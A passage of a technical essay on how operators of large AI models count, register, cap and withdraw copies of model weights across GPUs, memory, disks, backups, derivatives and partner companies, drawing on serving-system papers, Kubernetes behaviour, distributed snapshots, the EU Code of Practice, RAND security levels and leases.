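steps. The imaginary model in 16 blocks has 25 gigabytes per block, which takes half a second over a link of 400 gigabits a second, the speed in the paper's tests. Copying the model to one other node takes 16 steps, or 8 seconds. Filling 39 other nodes takes 21 steps, or 10.5 seconds. Once one node has the model, another 38 copies cost only 2.5 seconds more than the first. Such a system has less need to keep copies in reserve, though λScale still caches models in main memory where it can.

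During the transfer, λScale also creates replicas whose weights are split across nodes. In the paper's example, two nodes hold a four-block model that six others need. One source sends blocks 1 and 2 first to three of the six, while the other sends blocks 3 and 4 first to the remaining three. Once each receiver has two blocks, a node from the first group can pair with one from the second to answer requests, so the six receivers form three replicas. When the transfer is complete, each receiver has a full copy, making six replicas.

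Zhang and colleagues' system, BlitzScale, needs at most about one copy of each model in main memory for the whole cluster. It starts by spreading one copy of every model over the nodes' main memory, and a central manager records where each one is. Once a model is running on some GPUs, new replicas can get the weights from those GPUs, so the system can free the copy in main memory. In the paper's tests, BlitzScale's use of main memory stayed below one copy, while ServerlessLLM's grew with the number of nodes involved. BlitzScale would cut the imaginary operator's 40 sets in main memory to one or none, and the total from 143 to 104 or 103.

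Keeping only one copy in main memory didn't make starts slower. BlitzScale loaded six replicas of a model with 24 billion weights in 1.2 seconds, while a version of ServerlessLLM that always found the weights in each node's own main memory took about 2 seconds. These tests used clusters of only two and four nodes with fast networks, and if the node holding the single copy fails while no replica is running, the next load has to come from storage. Still, the results suggest that an operator with a good network could do without most of the copies in main memory. The manager's record would also be useful for a withdrawal, although it covers only GPUs and main memory, not files on disk.

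### Sleeping engines

As the WarmServe tests showed, moving the weights is only one part of a cold start. *PHOSv1* (Sun, Wei and Chen, 2026) deals with the other part, starting the serving program and setting up its GPU context (the driver's working state and the compiled routines that the model uses). Serving programs such as vLLM can do this in advance and then pause. A program paused this way is a sleeping engine. It discards its KV cache and keeps its weights in main memory, but its context stays on the GPU. A sleeping engine takes no requests, so it isn't a replica, and it has no loaded copy. An operator who counts only replicas and loaded copies would therefore miss the complete set of weights in main memory.

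The contexts limit how many engines can sleep on one server. In the paper's measurements, 24 sleeping models took up about 27 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes, not including weights. That leaves less room for the running model's KV caches. When sleeping models occupied 16 gigabytes, one model's output fell from 747 to 341 tokens a second.

PHOSv1 reduces this memory use by letting the sleeping engines share one context. Most pairs of popular models share between 59% and 99% of their compiled routines, so a central program can load each routine once for all of them. For 23 models, this cut the GPU memory for contexts by 98.1%, from 25.67 to 0.49 gibibytes. Waking an engine took 4.1 seconds on average, compared with 24.4 seconds for starting one from scratch.

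The method saves GPU memory but is likely to increase the number of copies. In a test with ten models on one GPU, the researchers allowed ordinary sleeping engines 6 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for roughly five at about 1.1 gibibytes each. PHOSv1 kept all ten models asleep, each with its weights in main memory, and the average wait for the first token fell from 147 to 19 seconds. PHOSv1 also has a GPU memory limit, at which it evicts the least frequently used model, but it will rarely reach that limit because 23 models take up 0.49 gibibytes.

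### Duplicates on the GPUs

Duplicates can also build up on a single GPU. Many companies want a private instance of a model, one that no other customer uses, and many of them choose the same popular models. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. If a cloud provider puts four customers' instances of it on one GPU, the GPU stores the same 16 gigabytes four times.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *gKSM*, estimated how common such duplication is by replaying activity records from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, in a simulated cluster of A100 GPUs. Under ServerlessLLM and under ordinary load balancing, the duplicate data in GPU memory reached 2,000 gigabytes, a duplication rate of 70%. They also simulated SLInfer, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) described under an earlier name in *LLM-Mesh*. SLInfer lets several models share a GPU, brings scattered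 instances of the same model together, and stops instances that have been idle for too long. Its duplication rate was still "more than 50%" according to the introduction of *gKSM*, or 50% according to a later passage.

The 70% isn't all waste. Gao and colleagues explain that load balancing spreads instances of one model over many nodes, which suggests that they count duplicates on different GPUs as well as on the same one. By that measure, 39 of the imaginary operator's 40 loaded copies (97.5%) are duplicates, even though each replica needs its own copy to work independently.

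The simulation also depends on the records of a single provider. The amount of duplication depends on how many customers run the same model and how busy their instances are, and this could be quite different at other providers. The work cited for the data is about serving diffusion models, most of which generate images, so the activity may not resemble that of language models. The result also applies only to models small enough for several instances to fit on one GPU, which excludes a 400-gigabyte model.

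Their own system, gKSM, removes duplicates within a GPU. Programs use GPU memory through virtual addresses, which the driver (the software that controls the GPU) links to physical memory in blocks called pages. Several programs can have links to the same physical page. With pages of 2 megabytes, a 16-gigabyte model has about 8,000 of them. When an instance loads its weights, gKSM does the following for each page:

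1. It intercepts the transfer from main memory to the GPU and computes a hash, a short number that depends on the page's contents.
2. It looks for the same hash among the pages already on the GPU.
3. If it finds one, it compares the two pages in full, since different pages can occasionally have the same hash. For this purpose it keeps a copy of the earlier page in main memory.
4. If the pages are identical, it links the new instance's virtual address to the existing physical page and frees the memory reserved for the new one. Otherwise the transfer goes ahead.

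The shared pages are read-only. If an instance tries to write to one, gKSM first gives it a private copy, so the other instances keep the original. This rarely happens with weights, which don't change while a model is running. A background scan also looks for duplicates in KV caches and other working data. With two instances of Qwen3-8B, gKSM saved 24.4 gigabytes, including 16.4 from the weights.

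gKSM merges pages only within one GPU, because reading another GPU's memory for every token would be too slow. An H100 GPU reads its own memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, but the links to neighbouring GPUs carry only about 0.9. The savings therefore depend on where the instances are. For each GPU with enough free capacity, gKSM estimates how much memory a new instance would add:

added memory = S + P − R

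An instance adds to a GPU its private data and any shareable data that is not already there. An instance with 16 gigabytes of shareable weights and 6 of private data adds 22 gigabytes to a GPU with unrelated models, but only 6 to a GPU that already runs the same model. gKSM chooses the GPU to which the instance would add the least data.

The test used a real server with four A100 GPUs and four instances on each. Without deduplication, the instances filled 96% to 97% of the memory. Deduplication reduced memory use by 19.9% when models from different families shared a GPU, and by 59.8% when gKSM placed related models together. The higher figure is plausible because keeping one 16-gigabyte set of weights instead of four saves 48 gigabytes, or 62% of the roughly 77 in use. In a separate test on one GPU, four instances handled 9.07 requests a second with gKSM and 4.22 without it, and a fifth instance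 could run only with gKSM.

The paper also simulates a whole cluster with data from Alibaba. With two nodes of eight GPUs, gKSM could serve 99.97% of the workload, compared with 78.2% for SLInfer and 26.9% for ServerlessLLM. This simulation has the same limits as the earlier one, and the measurements on the real server are better evidence of what deduplication saves.

### Logical and physical copies

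Deduplication requires distinguishing logical copies from physical ones. A logical copy is the complete set of weights available to one instance, and a physical copy is a set of weights actually stored in memory. Four instances of one model on a GPU with gKSM have four logical copies and one physical copy. GPU memory use would suggest one instance, while a list of running programs would show four.

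Both numbers matter for theft. Each of the four instances can read all the weights, so an intruder who takes over any one can get the complete model. The GPU holds one physical copy of the weights, but the pages that gKSM keeps for comparison amount to another in main memory. If each GPU had only one instance to begin with, deduplication would save nothing and could add a copy.

Withdrawing the model ultimately requires removing the physical copy, which lasts as long as any instance uses it. Stopping three of the four instances frees their private data but none of the shared weights, so the number of logical copies falls from four to one while the number of physical copies stays at one.

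Derivatives complicate the count further because they can share memory pages with the original model. Gao and colleagues found that sharing pages between Qwen3-8B and its fine-tuned versions would save between 15.2% and 81.6% of GPU memory, depending on the version. Suppose a derivative shares 80% of its pages with the original. A GPU that runs both then holds two logical copies of different models but only 1.2 sets of physical weights. If the operator withdraws the original but keeps the derivative, 80% of the original's pages stay on the GPU because the derivative still uses them.

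Object storage services commonly protect a file against disk failures by keeping several physical copies of it, or by spreading it over many disks with some redundancy. The operator sees one file in each region, so the three regional sets in the example are logical copies, and the provider may hold more than three physical copies on its disks. The total of 143 therefore counts only the copies visible to the operator's own software.

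## Why might an operator not know how many copies it has?

An operator usually has a good idea of how many replicas it runs, because they are expensive, but it can more easily lose track of stored copies and derivatives. Assuming a price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a node with eight accelerators costs about $11,700 a month, so somebody will ask about an unexplained one on the bill. Storing another 400-gigabyte set of files costs about $8 a month, assuming two cents per gigabyte, and probably nobody will ask about that. The real prices would have to be very different to change this conclusion.

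An operator may lose count of its copies for technical reasons, such as network faults and backups, even if one team runs its entire service. These mechanisms are well understood. Other causes are organisational, because research teams, cloud providers and partner companies may all hold weights. These causes are plausible, but there is less evidence for them.

### Four replicas behind a broken connection

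A control plane counts replicas from its own records, which it updates with messages from the nodes. In Kubernetes, a program called the kubelet runs on each node, where it starts and stops Pods and sends regular signals, called heartbeats, to the control plane. When the heartbeats stop, the control plane can't distinguish a node that has lost power from one that is working normally but has lost its connection.

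Suppose the imaginary operator manages all 40 replicas from one control plane, with 20 idle nodes in reserve, and a network fault cuts off four of the nodes that run replicas. According to *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division (AWS) based on its own observations, the control plane marks a node as unhealthy after 40 seconds without a heartbeat. It waits another five minutes in case the node comes back, then marks the node's Pods for deletion and starts replacements elsewhere. It normally does this for no more than one node every ten seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, so it reaches the fourth node about half a minute after the first.

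When a node is cut off from the control plane, the order to stop can't reach the old replicas on it. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* notes that Pods scheduled for deletion may keep running on such a node. Whether they still answer users depends on which connections have failed, but their weights stay in accelerator memory either way. Once the replacements have loaded, 44 replicas are running, but Kubernetes' main count is 40.

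| Situation | Main count | Terminating | Actually running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the fault | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Replacements have loaded | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| An administrator force-deletes the four old Pods | 40 | 0 | 44 |
| The connection is back | 40 | 0 | 40 |

As during an update, the main count of 40 leaves out terminating replicas. Adding the 4 that Kubernetes counts separately gives 44, but those 4 may have stopped. The operator can conclude only that between 40 and 44 replicas are running. Kubernetes would show the same two counts with only 40 replicas running if the four nodes had lost power or had restarted while cut off. According to AWS, a restarted kubelet has to get its list of Pods from the control plane before it can start any. In a cloud, the control plane can narrow the range by checking whether the provider still lists each machine. If the provider doesn't, the control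 plane removes that node from its records.

If each copy of a model runs in a Kubernetes Pod, forced deletion can make the operator's count too low. An administrator may manually delete the records of Pods that are stuck in the terminating state. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* warns that this doesn't wait for the node to confirm that a Pod has stopped, so a replacement can duplicate a Pod that is still running.

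The warning concerns StatefulSets, workloads in which every Pod has a unique, fixed name. A StatefulSet doesn't replace a lost Pod until the old Pod's record is deleted. An operator that ran its 40 replicas this way could reach 36 during the fault and would never have more than 40 running, unless someone forced the deletion. Its count would be more reliable, but it would lose a tenth of its capacity until the fault ended.

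A larger fault doesn't always cause a larger error. If at least 55% of the nodes in a zone (nodes the operator has labelled as sharing a location) stop responding while others in the zone still do, Kubernetes slows the replacement of their Pods to one node every 100 seconds. In clusters of up to 50 nodes, it stops replacing them altogether. AWS has raised that limit to 100,000 nodes, so its service stops replacing Pods in practically any cluster with such a fault. If all 60 of the operator's nodes were in one zone on AWS and 33 were cut off, the count of 40 would stay correct, except that AWS occasionally saw the Pods on a single node replaced anyway in testing.

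Losing contact with a whole zone makes the count less accurate if other zones still respond, because Kubernetes then replaces the unreachable replicas at the normal rate. Suppose a cluster has three zones of 20 nodes and runs 40 replicas, 13 of them in one zone. If Kubernetes lost contact with that zone, it would start 13 replacements and report 40 replicas while 53 were running.

AWS cautions that it tested one particular application and configuration, but its results agree with the Kubernetes documentation, so this cause is well evidenced. It is less clear how often it matters. Hardware faults are common, and Noor and colleagues describe them as unavoidable in large accelerator clusters, but few of them cut off a node that keeps working. The error ends when the connection returns, and since every replica fills a node, the operator can't be running more than 60 replicas.

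The control plane can also miss a loaded copy when nothing has failed. An engineer might log in to an idle node and start the model by hand for a quick test. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the scheduler doesn't count programs that the kubelet doesn't manage when it adds up the resources in use on a node. The node would therefore look free even though its accelerators were full. A tool that measures accelerator memory directly would reveal this copy, as well as any weights that a system had loaded ahead of demand.

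### Counting while the number changes

An operator with a separate control plane in each region has to add up counts taken at slightly different moments. Suppose the first region has 19 replicas and the second has 12, and the operator moves one from the first to the second. The first region stops a replica and sends the second an instruction to start one. If a replica being moved counts as one, the total should stay at 31. But if the operator counts the first region before the move and the second after it, it gets 19 + 13 = 32. If it counts the second region before the move and the first after it, it gets 12 + 18 = 30.

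In 1985, the computer scientists Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, described this problem with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. Depending on the order in which an observer records the parts of the system, the record can show two tokens or none. Recording everything at the same instant would solve the problem, but the machines have no common clock. Their method uses a special message called a marker instead. Applied to the regions, it works as follows:

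1. Any region can begin. It records its own number and sends a marker to every region it communicates with, before it sends them anything else.
2. A region that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its number does so at once, then sends out markers of its own.
3. A region that has already recorded its number also notes any move that arrives from another region before that region's marker does. Such a move was in transit.

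Suppose the second region begins, records 12 and sends its marker. The first region has just sent the instruction to start a replica, so it records 18 when the marker arrives and sends its own marker back. The instruction reaches the second region before that marker, so the second region records one replica in transit, and the total is 18 + 12 + 1 = 31. The method gives a consistent result whichever region begins, as long as messages between two regions arrive complete and in the order they were sent.

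A total that is off by one or two is good enough for everyday purposes, but the error matters more when an operator withdraws a model and wants to confirm that no copies are left. Suppose the last copy is being sent from the first region to the second, and the first region deletes its files as soon as it has sent them. If the operator checks the second region before the files arrive and the first region after the deletion, it will find no copy in either. It will then conclude that the model is gone, even though a copy is about to arrive in the second region.

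Chandy and Lamport designed their method to detect "stable properties", conditions that stay true once they become true. One of their examples is the disappearance of every token from a system. "No copies exist and none are in transit" is also a stable property, provided that new copies can only come from existing ones. If a snapshot shows that this condition holds, no copy can appear later.

The snapshot's guarantee covers only the machines that take part. Each process can record only its own state and messages, so the method needs all of them to cooperate. If a node is cut off, the marker doesn't reach it and the snapshot doesn't finish, so the operator at least knows that something is missing. A machine that was never on the list is more dangerous, because the snapshot finishes without it and the total looks complete. A backup disk on a shelf can't take part, and the model could be restored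 from it long after a snapshot had found no copies.

The possibility of this counting error follows from logic alone, but in practice the error is probably small for replicas. Only copies that move or change during the count can cause it, and a stable service has few of those at any moment.

### Files that survive deletion

Storage systems are designed to prevent accidental deletion, which also makes deliberate deletion difficult. Model weights can survive deletion in three common ways.

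- Object versions. If an operator has switched on versioning in its object storage, deleting a file by name only adds a marker that hides it. The data stay until someone deletes that particular version or an expiry rule removes it.
- Disk snapshots. (These have nothing to do with Chandy and Lamport's snapshots.) A disk snapshot preserves the contents of a disk at one moment. The storage system keeps every block of data that a snapshot refers to, even after someone has deleted the file from the disk itself.
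- Backups. A backup program copies files to a separate place on a schedule and keeps each backup for a fixed time, often under a different account.

Suppose the operator keeps nightly disk snapshots for 30 days and weekly backups for a year, and deletes a year-old model from the disk on 1 March. An ordinary search of the disk finds nothing, but the weights are still in 30 snapshots and 52 backups. The last of those snapshots expires on 30 March, and the last backup the following February. Storage use is a poor guide to how many copies are left, because snapshots and backups usually share unchanged data, and these 82 logical copies may take up the space of only one or two physical ones.

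When an administrator deletes the Pods in a StatefulSet, Kubernetes leaves their storage volumes in place so that the data can be copied off. Deleting the claim that ties a volume to a Pod may then delete the data, depending on the settings. An administrator who removes all the replicas of a model and sees an empty list may therefore not have deleted any of the model's files.

These are standard functions of storage systems, so weights can certainly survive this way. The number of surviving copies depends on the operator's settings. Few operators would pay to back up the cache disks on their serving nodes, since they can fetch those files again, so most surviving copies probably come from the regional stores and researchers' storage. The team that manages backups is often separate from the team that runs the model, and it may never hear that the model was withdrawn.

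### Copies that a hash search misses

An operator could look for forgotten copies by hashing every file it has and comparing the results with the hashes of the original weights. With a modern hash function, a match is practically proof that two files are identical. But the search would miss a copy with even one altered weight, because changing a single bit gives a completely different hash.

The operator can search for copies more reliably by hashing each table of weights separately instead of the whole file, or by comparing the weights themselves.

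| What happened to the weights | Hash of each file | Hash of each table | Comparison of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone renamed or moved the files | Match | Match | Identical |
| Software regrouped whole tables into different files | No match | Match | Identical |
| Software cut the tables into shards | No match | No match | Identical once reassembled |
| Quantisation | No match | No match | Close |
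| Fine-tuning of all weights | No match | No match | Close |

Resharding a model, like ServerlessLLM's conversion of uploaded files, prevents a hash search from finding the copy, even though the weights are unchanged. The same model split into eight shards and into sixteen may have no file hashes in common.

Quantisation changes a model's weights only slightly. For example, rounding the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.87 and 0.31 to the nearest quarter gives 0, −0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of resemblance, is the sum of the products of matching numbers divided by the product of the two lists' lengths (the square roots of their sums of squares). Here it is 0.995 / (1.072 × 0.935), or about 0.99. Identical lists score 1, and long lists of unrelated weights usually score close to 0. Fine-tuning also usually leaves most weights near their old values, so comparing weights this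 way can identify many derivatives.

The comparison takes far more work than a hash search because the software has to open each file, parse its format and match the corresponding tables. It fails on encrypted or compressed files, and on derivatives with a different structure, such as one from which a developer has removed some layers. Searching by size as well adds little work. Few files are as large as 400 gigabytes, or even the 100 gigabytes of a quantised version, so a person can look into the unexplained ones. This search would miss a model saved as hundreds of small files, unless it added up the sizes of whole folders.

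### Copies in other hands

Large developers have several teams and several lists of machines, and their research clusters are a likely source of unrecorded copies. Training programs save the weights at regular intervals so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work, and one of these checkpoints from late in training may be almost as capable as the finished model. Researchers then copy the finished model to test it, study it or fine-tune it. As an illustration, if five teams each keep the original and two fine-tuned versions, they hold 15 complete sets of weights that are not recorded in the serving system, and a search for the original's hash would miss the ten fine-tuned ones. A developer with strict rules for research storage might have far fewer.

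Other companies may also hold the weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, from blocking individual users to shutting the model down and destroying it. It advises developers to plan for everyone else with access to the model or influence over its use, including partner companies that have the weights and the providers of the computers it runs on, who may be particularly well placed to monitor the model or shut it down. It also recommends making sure beforehand that these companies adopt the developer's tools and procedures.

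A developer can follow this advice only if it can trace which companies host the model. Suppose the imaginary operator has licensed its model to a partner that runs ten replicas in its own cloud account. If the operator deleted all 143 of its own sets, its control plane would show zero while the partner's replicas kept running. To have those shut down, the operator would need to know that the partner has the model, and its contract would have to let it demand a shutdown.

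O'Brien and colleagues limit their advice to models that users reach through an interface the developer controls. Their recommendations show that by 2023 people who planned for emergencies thought developers had to prepare for other companies hosting their models, but they can't show how many developers had lost track of copies at partner companies.

Outside evaluators are a smaller concern. Those who test a model through the same kind of interface customers use add no copies. Evaluators who need to examine the weights might work on the developer's own machines or receive a copy of them. If they receive a copy, the developer has to record where it is kept and confirm that it is deleted when the work ends.

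The best-documented example of one model running in many places comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company was serving its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and customers could reach them through Anthropic itself or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Each kind of chip needs different optimisations, but Anthropic aimed to give users answers of the same quality on all of them.

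Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts, so the same model was running in at least two separate groups of servers. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Another bug, which caused errors such as stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, affected copies on Anthropic's own TPU service but not those that customers reached through Amazon or Google.

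Anthropic began to release a correction for the first bug on 4 September. It had reached all of Anthropic's own service and Google's cloud by 16 September, and Amazon's by 18 September. For up to two weeks, servers running the same model followed different rules depending on where they were. An urgent withdrawal could well go faster than a routine correction, but it would have to reach all the same places. In a later announcement, Anthropic described Claude as available on the three largest clouds, which adds Microsoft's. A new sales channel doesn't necessarily mean new copies, because a cloud company can also pass its customers' requests to existing servers.

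The case is good evidence that one model can run in several differently managed places, but not that Anthropic didn't know how many copies it had. If anything, it suggests that Anthropic did know, because a company that can trace a fault to fewer than one in 250,000 requests on one cloud must have detailed records of which servers handled which requests. The engineers had trouble noticing that some copies were behaving differently from others, partly because each bug showed up differently on different platforms.

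The postmortem doesn't give the number of replicas or stored copies. It covers only servers that were answering requests, which are the copies a developer is most likely to know about. A forgotten set of model files answers no requests and causes no complaints, so it wouldn't appear in such a report. To find out how well a developer knows its stored copies, an audit would have to search its storage, backups, research clusters and partners' machines, then compare the results with the developer's own list.

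## How can an operator register, cap and withdraw its copies?

An auditor can compare a search of the machines with the developer's own list of copies only if the developer keeps such a list. A voluntary European Union code calls for one from the largest developers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) gives more detailed advice on where copies may be and who may make them. Neither document specifies how to keep the list accurate when serving software creates and deletes copies all day.

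### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute has put the code's security rules online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Appendix 4.2 covers "unreleased" model weights, also called parameters, and asks for "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". To achieve this, a developer keeps a secure internal register of every device and location where the weights are stored, and sets up alerts for copying to any device it doesn't manage.

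A register of "stored" weights would leave out some of the imaginary operator's 143 sets. The 63 on node disks and in regional stores clearly belong in it. The 40 on accelerators are in use, and the appendix has separate measures for those. The 40 in main memory are a borderline case, because the appendix mentions non-persistent memory in an item about "temporary storage". A register can also be shorter if it lists places instead of copies, since a research server that holds the original model and two fine-tuned versions would need one line instead of three.

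*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition, gives the full commitment to which the appendix belongs. The commitment applies until the weights are available for public download or the developer has securely deleted them, so the "unreleased" models it covers include those that customers use through a chatbot. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As open-weight models improve, a developer's older models therefore become exempt, including retired ones that it still stores.

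*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and the chapter probably doesn't apply to them, since its chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but can show compliance in other ways.

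Signatories can replace the register with another measure that achieves the same objective if they justify this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The report describes the developer's security measures, which is different from handing over the register or stating how many copies exist. The appendix sets no maximum number of copies.

### RAND's security levels

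RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop more capable attackers.

| Level | Where weights may be | Rules for making copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly in cloud data centres | The operator logs access to the weights |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | The operator blocks copies that break the security rules, or searches for them regularly |
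| SL3 | In a small number of centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Several people approve each full copy, and at most 20 people can make one |
| SL4 | In isolated storage | As SL3 |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, except for production use | As SL3 |

RAND's summary of SL2 says the operator should centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. But the detailed list allows untracked copies made by researchers inside the company's network, as long as those copies also meet the security requirements. An operator can therefore meet SL2 without knowing how many copies it has. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. At that level researchers can't simply make another copy, so the operator should know how many exist.

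The SL3 approval rule requires a senior executive, such as the head of information security, to be among the people who approve a full copy. That is practical for a new data centre but hard to apply to a serving system, where an autoscaler can double the number of replicas every 15 seconds. RAND also describes the approval as covering a predetermined number of copies, which suggests that the approvers could set a ceiling and let software create copies up to it.

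The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The limit of 20 people is best read as RAND's judgement, since no experiment supports it. The argument for few locations is stronger. RAND points out that extra, less secure copies can undo otherwise thorough protection, because a thief needs only one of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes keeping the weights in few places, namely the data centre that trained them and perhaps a few others, but its reason is that nobody can monitor all use of a model without monitoring every running instance.

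RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is less demanding on this point. The appendix with its full list of controls recommends a central inventory of production models, with rules on who may access them. Because the inventory lists models rather than copies, a single entry could cover all 143 sets of weights. The guide's shorter list for the deployment phase omits the inventory. The appendix also recommends regular backups of the weights, which protect against loss but give the operator more copies to track.

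### What to record

To be useful for a withdrawal, a register should have one entry for each complete set of weights. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy number | 87 |
| Model | Medical version 2 |
| Parent | General model, version 5 |
| Place | Disk of node 31, second region |
| Form | Eight shards, 16 bits per weight |
| Hashes | One for each shard |
| Encryption key | Key 412 |
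| Responsible team | Serving |
| Approved under | Ceiling of 70 stored copies, agreed in January |
| Expires | 30 June, unless renewed |
| Last seen | 3 March, 02:10 |
| State | Present |

The hashes are taken from this particular form of the model, so a search can recognise the shards on node 31 even though they don't match the original files. The "last seen" field shows how old the evidence is, which matters because an entry that a scan confirmed last night is much better evidence than one somebody typed in two years ago. For a copy at a partner company, the entry also needs a contact person and the contract clause that lets the operator demand deletion.

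Software has to write most of the entries, because starting one replica on a new node creates three sets of weights within minutes. The software should write a "planned" entry before it makes a copy. If it crashes between the two steps, the register then contains an entry without a copy, which is less dangerous than a copy without an entry. For deletion, it should remove the files first and then change the entry. As long as all copying goes through this software, the register may then list too many copies after a crash, but never too few.

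### Linking derivatives to their parents

Each entry names only the direct parent of a model, and software can work out the rest. Suppose an operator has a base model and these derivatives:

- a legal version and a medical version, both fine-tuned from the base model;
- a compact legal version, quantised from the legal version;
- a mixed version, which merges the medical version with an unrelated model.

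If the base model turns out to contain dangerous knowledge, the software starts a list with the base model and repeatedly adds every model that has a parent on the list. The first round adds the legal and medical versions, and the second adds the compact and mixed versions. The third finds nothing new, so the list is complete. If only the medical training data were faulty, the list would start with the medical version, and the software would add only the mixed version. The parent field has to allow more than one entry because the mixed version has two parents.

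The procedure finds the candidates for withdrawal, and people then decide which of them share the problem. The operator may also want to link models that were trained on the base model's answers. These need a different label because they contain none of the base model's weights, but they may have acquired the same knowledge.

Researchers won't always fill in the parent field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for recovering this information from the weights, and researchers have used such methods to reconstruct a family tree of models. The paper also describes watermarks, small patterns of noise added across the weights that can identify a model or a single copy of it. If an operator gave every location its own watermark, it could tell where a stray file came from. But each location's files would then have different hashes, and the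 register would have to hold all of them.

### Comparing the register with the machines

Regular scans of disks, storage accounts and accelerator memory show whether the register is right.

| In the register | Found by the scan | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Normal operation | Update "last seen" |
| Yes | No | A cache removed the copy, or the disk is offline | Find out which before closing the entry |
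| No | Yes | Someone made a copy by hand or restored a backup | Find the owner, then register or delete the copy |
| No | No | The copy is somewhere the scan doesn't reach | Look for it in other ways |

The copies in the last row are the most worrying, and the operator can only estimate how many there are. One way is to use a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a scan finds 12 unregistered copies, a separate survey of the research teams finds 10, and 8 copies appear in both results. The survey found 8 of the scan's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all unregistered copies, its 10 copies imply a total of about 15. The two searches together found 14 different copies (12 + 10 − 8), so about one is still missing.

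The real number of missing copies is probably higher than the estimate, which assumes that the survey is no more likely to miss a copy that the scan missed than any other copy. This assumption is doubtful because the scan can't detect a backup disk that nobody has connected for years, and the team has probably forgotten it too. The method is still useful as a warning, because little overlap between the two searches means that many copies remain undiscovered.

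### Caps

A quota is the largest number of copies that the operator allows. Admission control enforces it by checking each request for a new copy and rejecting any that would exceed the quota. Kubernetes, for instance, can reject a new Pod when a team has used up its quota of Pods or accelerators.

A quota check has to read the count and reserve a place in a single step. Suppose the quota is 40 and 39 replicas are running. If two regions read 39 at the same moment, both may start a replica, and the total becomes 41. A central register avoids this by handling one request at a time. The operator can instead divide the quota among the regions in advance, for example into 19, 12 and 9. Each region can then decide on its own, but a busy region can't use places that are free elsewhere.

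An operator has to choose what the quota covers. If each version of a model has a quota of 40, an update can lead to 80 loaded copies, 40 old and 40 new. A shared quota of 40 prevents this, but the operator then has to replace replicas in place or set the quota higher than normal operation needs. Stored copies need a separate quota, since halving the number of replicas barely reduces the number of stored files.

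The effect of a quota also depends on which replicas are counted. If the count leaves out the four replicas that a network fault cut off in the earlier example, 44 can run under a quota of 40. If the count includes them, the total stays at 40, but only 36 are reachable until the fault ends.

Lowering a quota usually blocks new copies without stopping old ones, so an operator that has 40 copies running and cuts the quota to 20 also has to stop 20 of them. An engineer who starts a copy by hand bypasses the quota check. The operator can make this harder by having the storage system release the weights, or their decryption key, only to a machine with a reserved place in the quota. Special hardware can enforce the same rule more strictly.

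### Leases

The four unreachable replicas cause the quota problem because they don't need anyone's permission to continue, and a lease changes that. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They wanted to let workstations keep local copies of files without using outdated ones. In their example, a workstation that opens a program file gets a 10-second lease on it. If it needs the file again after 5 seconds, it can use its own copy without asking the file server. Anyone who wants to change the file has to wait until each leaseholder has agreed or its lease has run out, so a crashed workstation can delay the change by at most 10 seconds.

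For a model, the right in question is permission to run. It works as follows:

1. The register gives each replica a lease that ends at a stated time, ten minutes ahead.
2. The replica asks for a new lease every five minutes.
3. If the replica has no valid lease when its clock reaches the stated time, it stops answering requests.
4. To revoke a copy, the register refuses to renew its lease.

Suppose the clocks of the replica and the register can differ by up to 5 seconds. In the worst case, the register revokes a copy immediately after renewing its lease, and the copy's clock is 5 seconds slow. A copy that follows the rule then stops 10 minutes and 5 seconds after the revocation at the latest. Gray and Cheriton put the safety margin on the holder's side:

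holder's term = server's term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

With a delivery time of 0.1 seconds, a ten-minute lease lets the replica run for 9 minutes and 54.9 seconds. Because the replica stops slightly early, the register can treat the lease as lasting the full ten minutes.

Leases also solve the problem of the four unreachable replicas. The register waits 10 minutes and 5 seconds after their last renewal and then allows replacements, because the old replicas must have stopped by then. This ensures that the number of running replicas never exceeds 40, even though the register can't reach the nodes. The operator is down to 36 replicas for about ten minutes, plus the time it takes to load the new ones.

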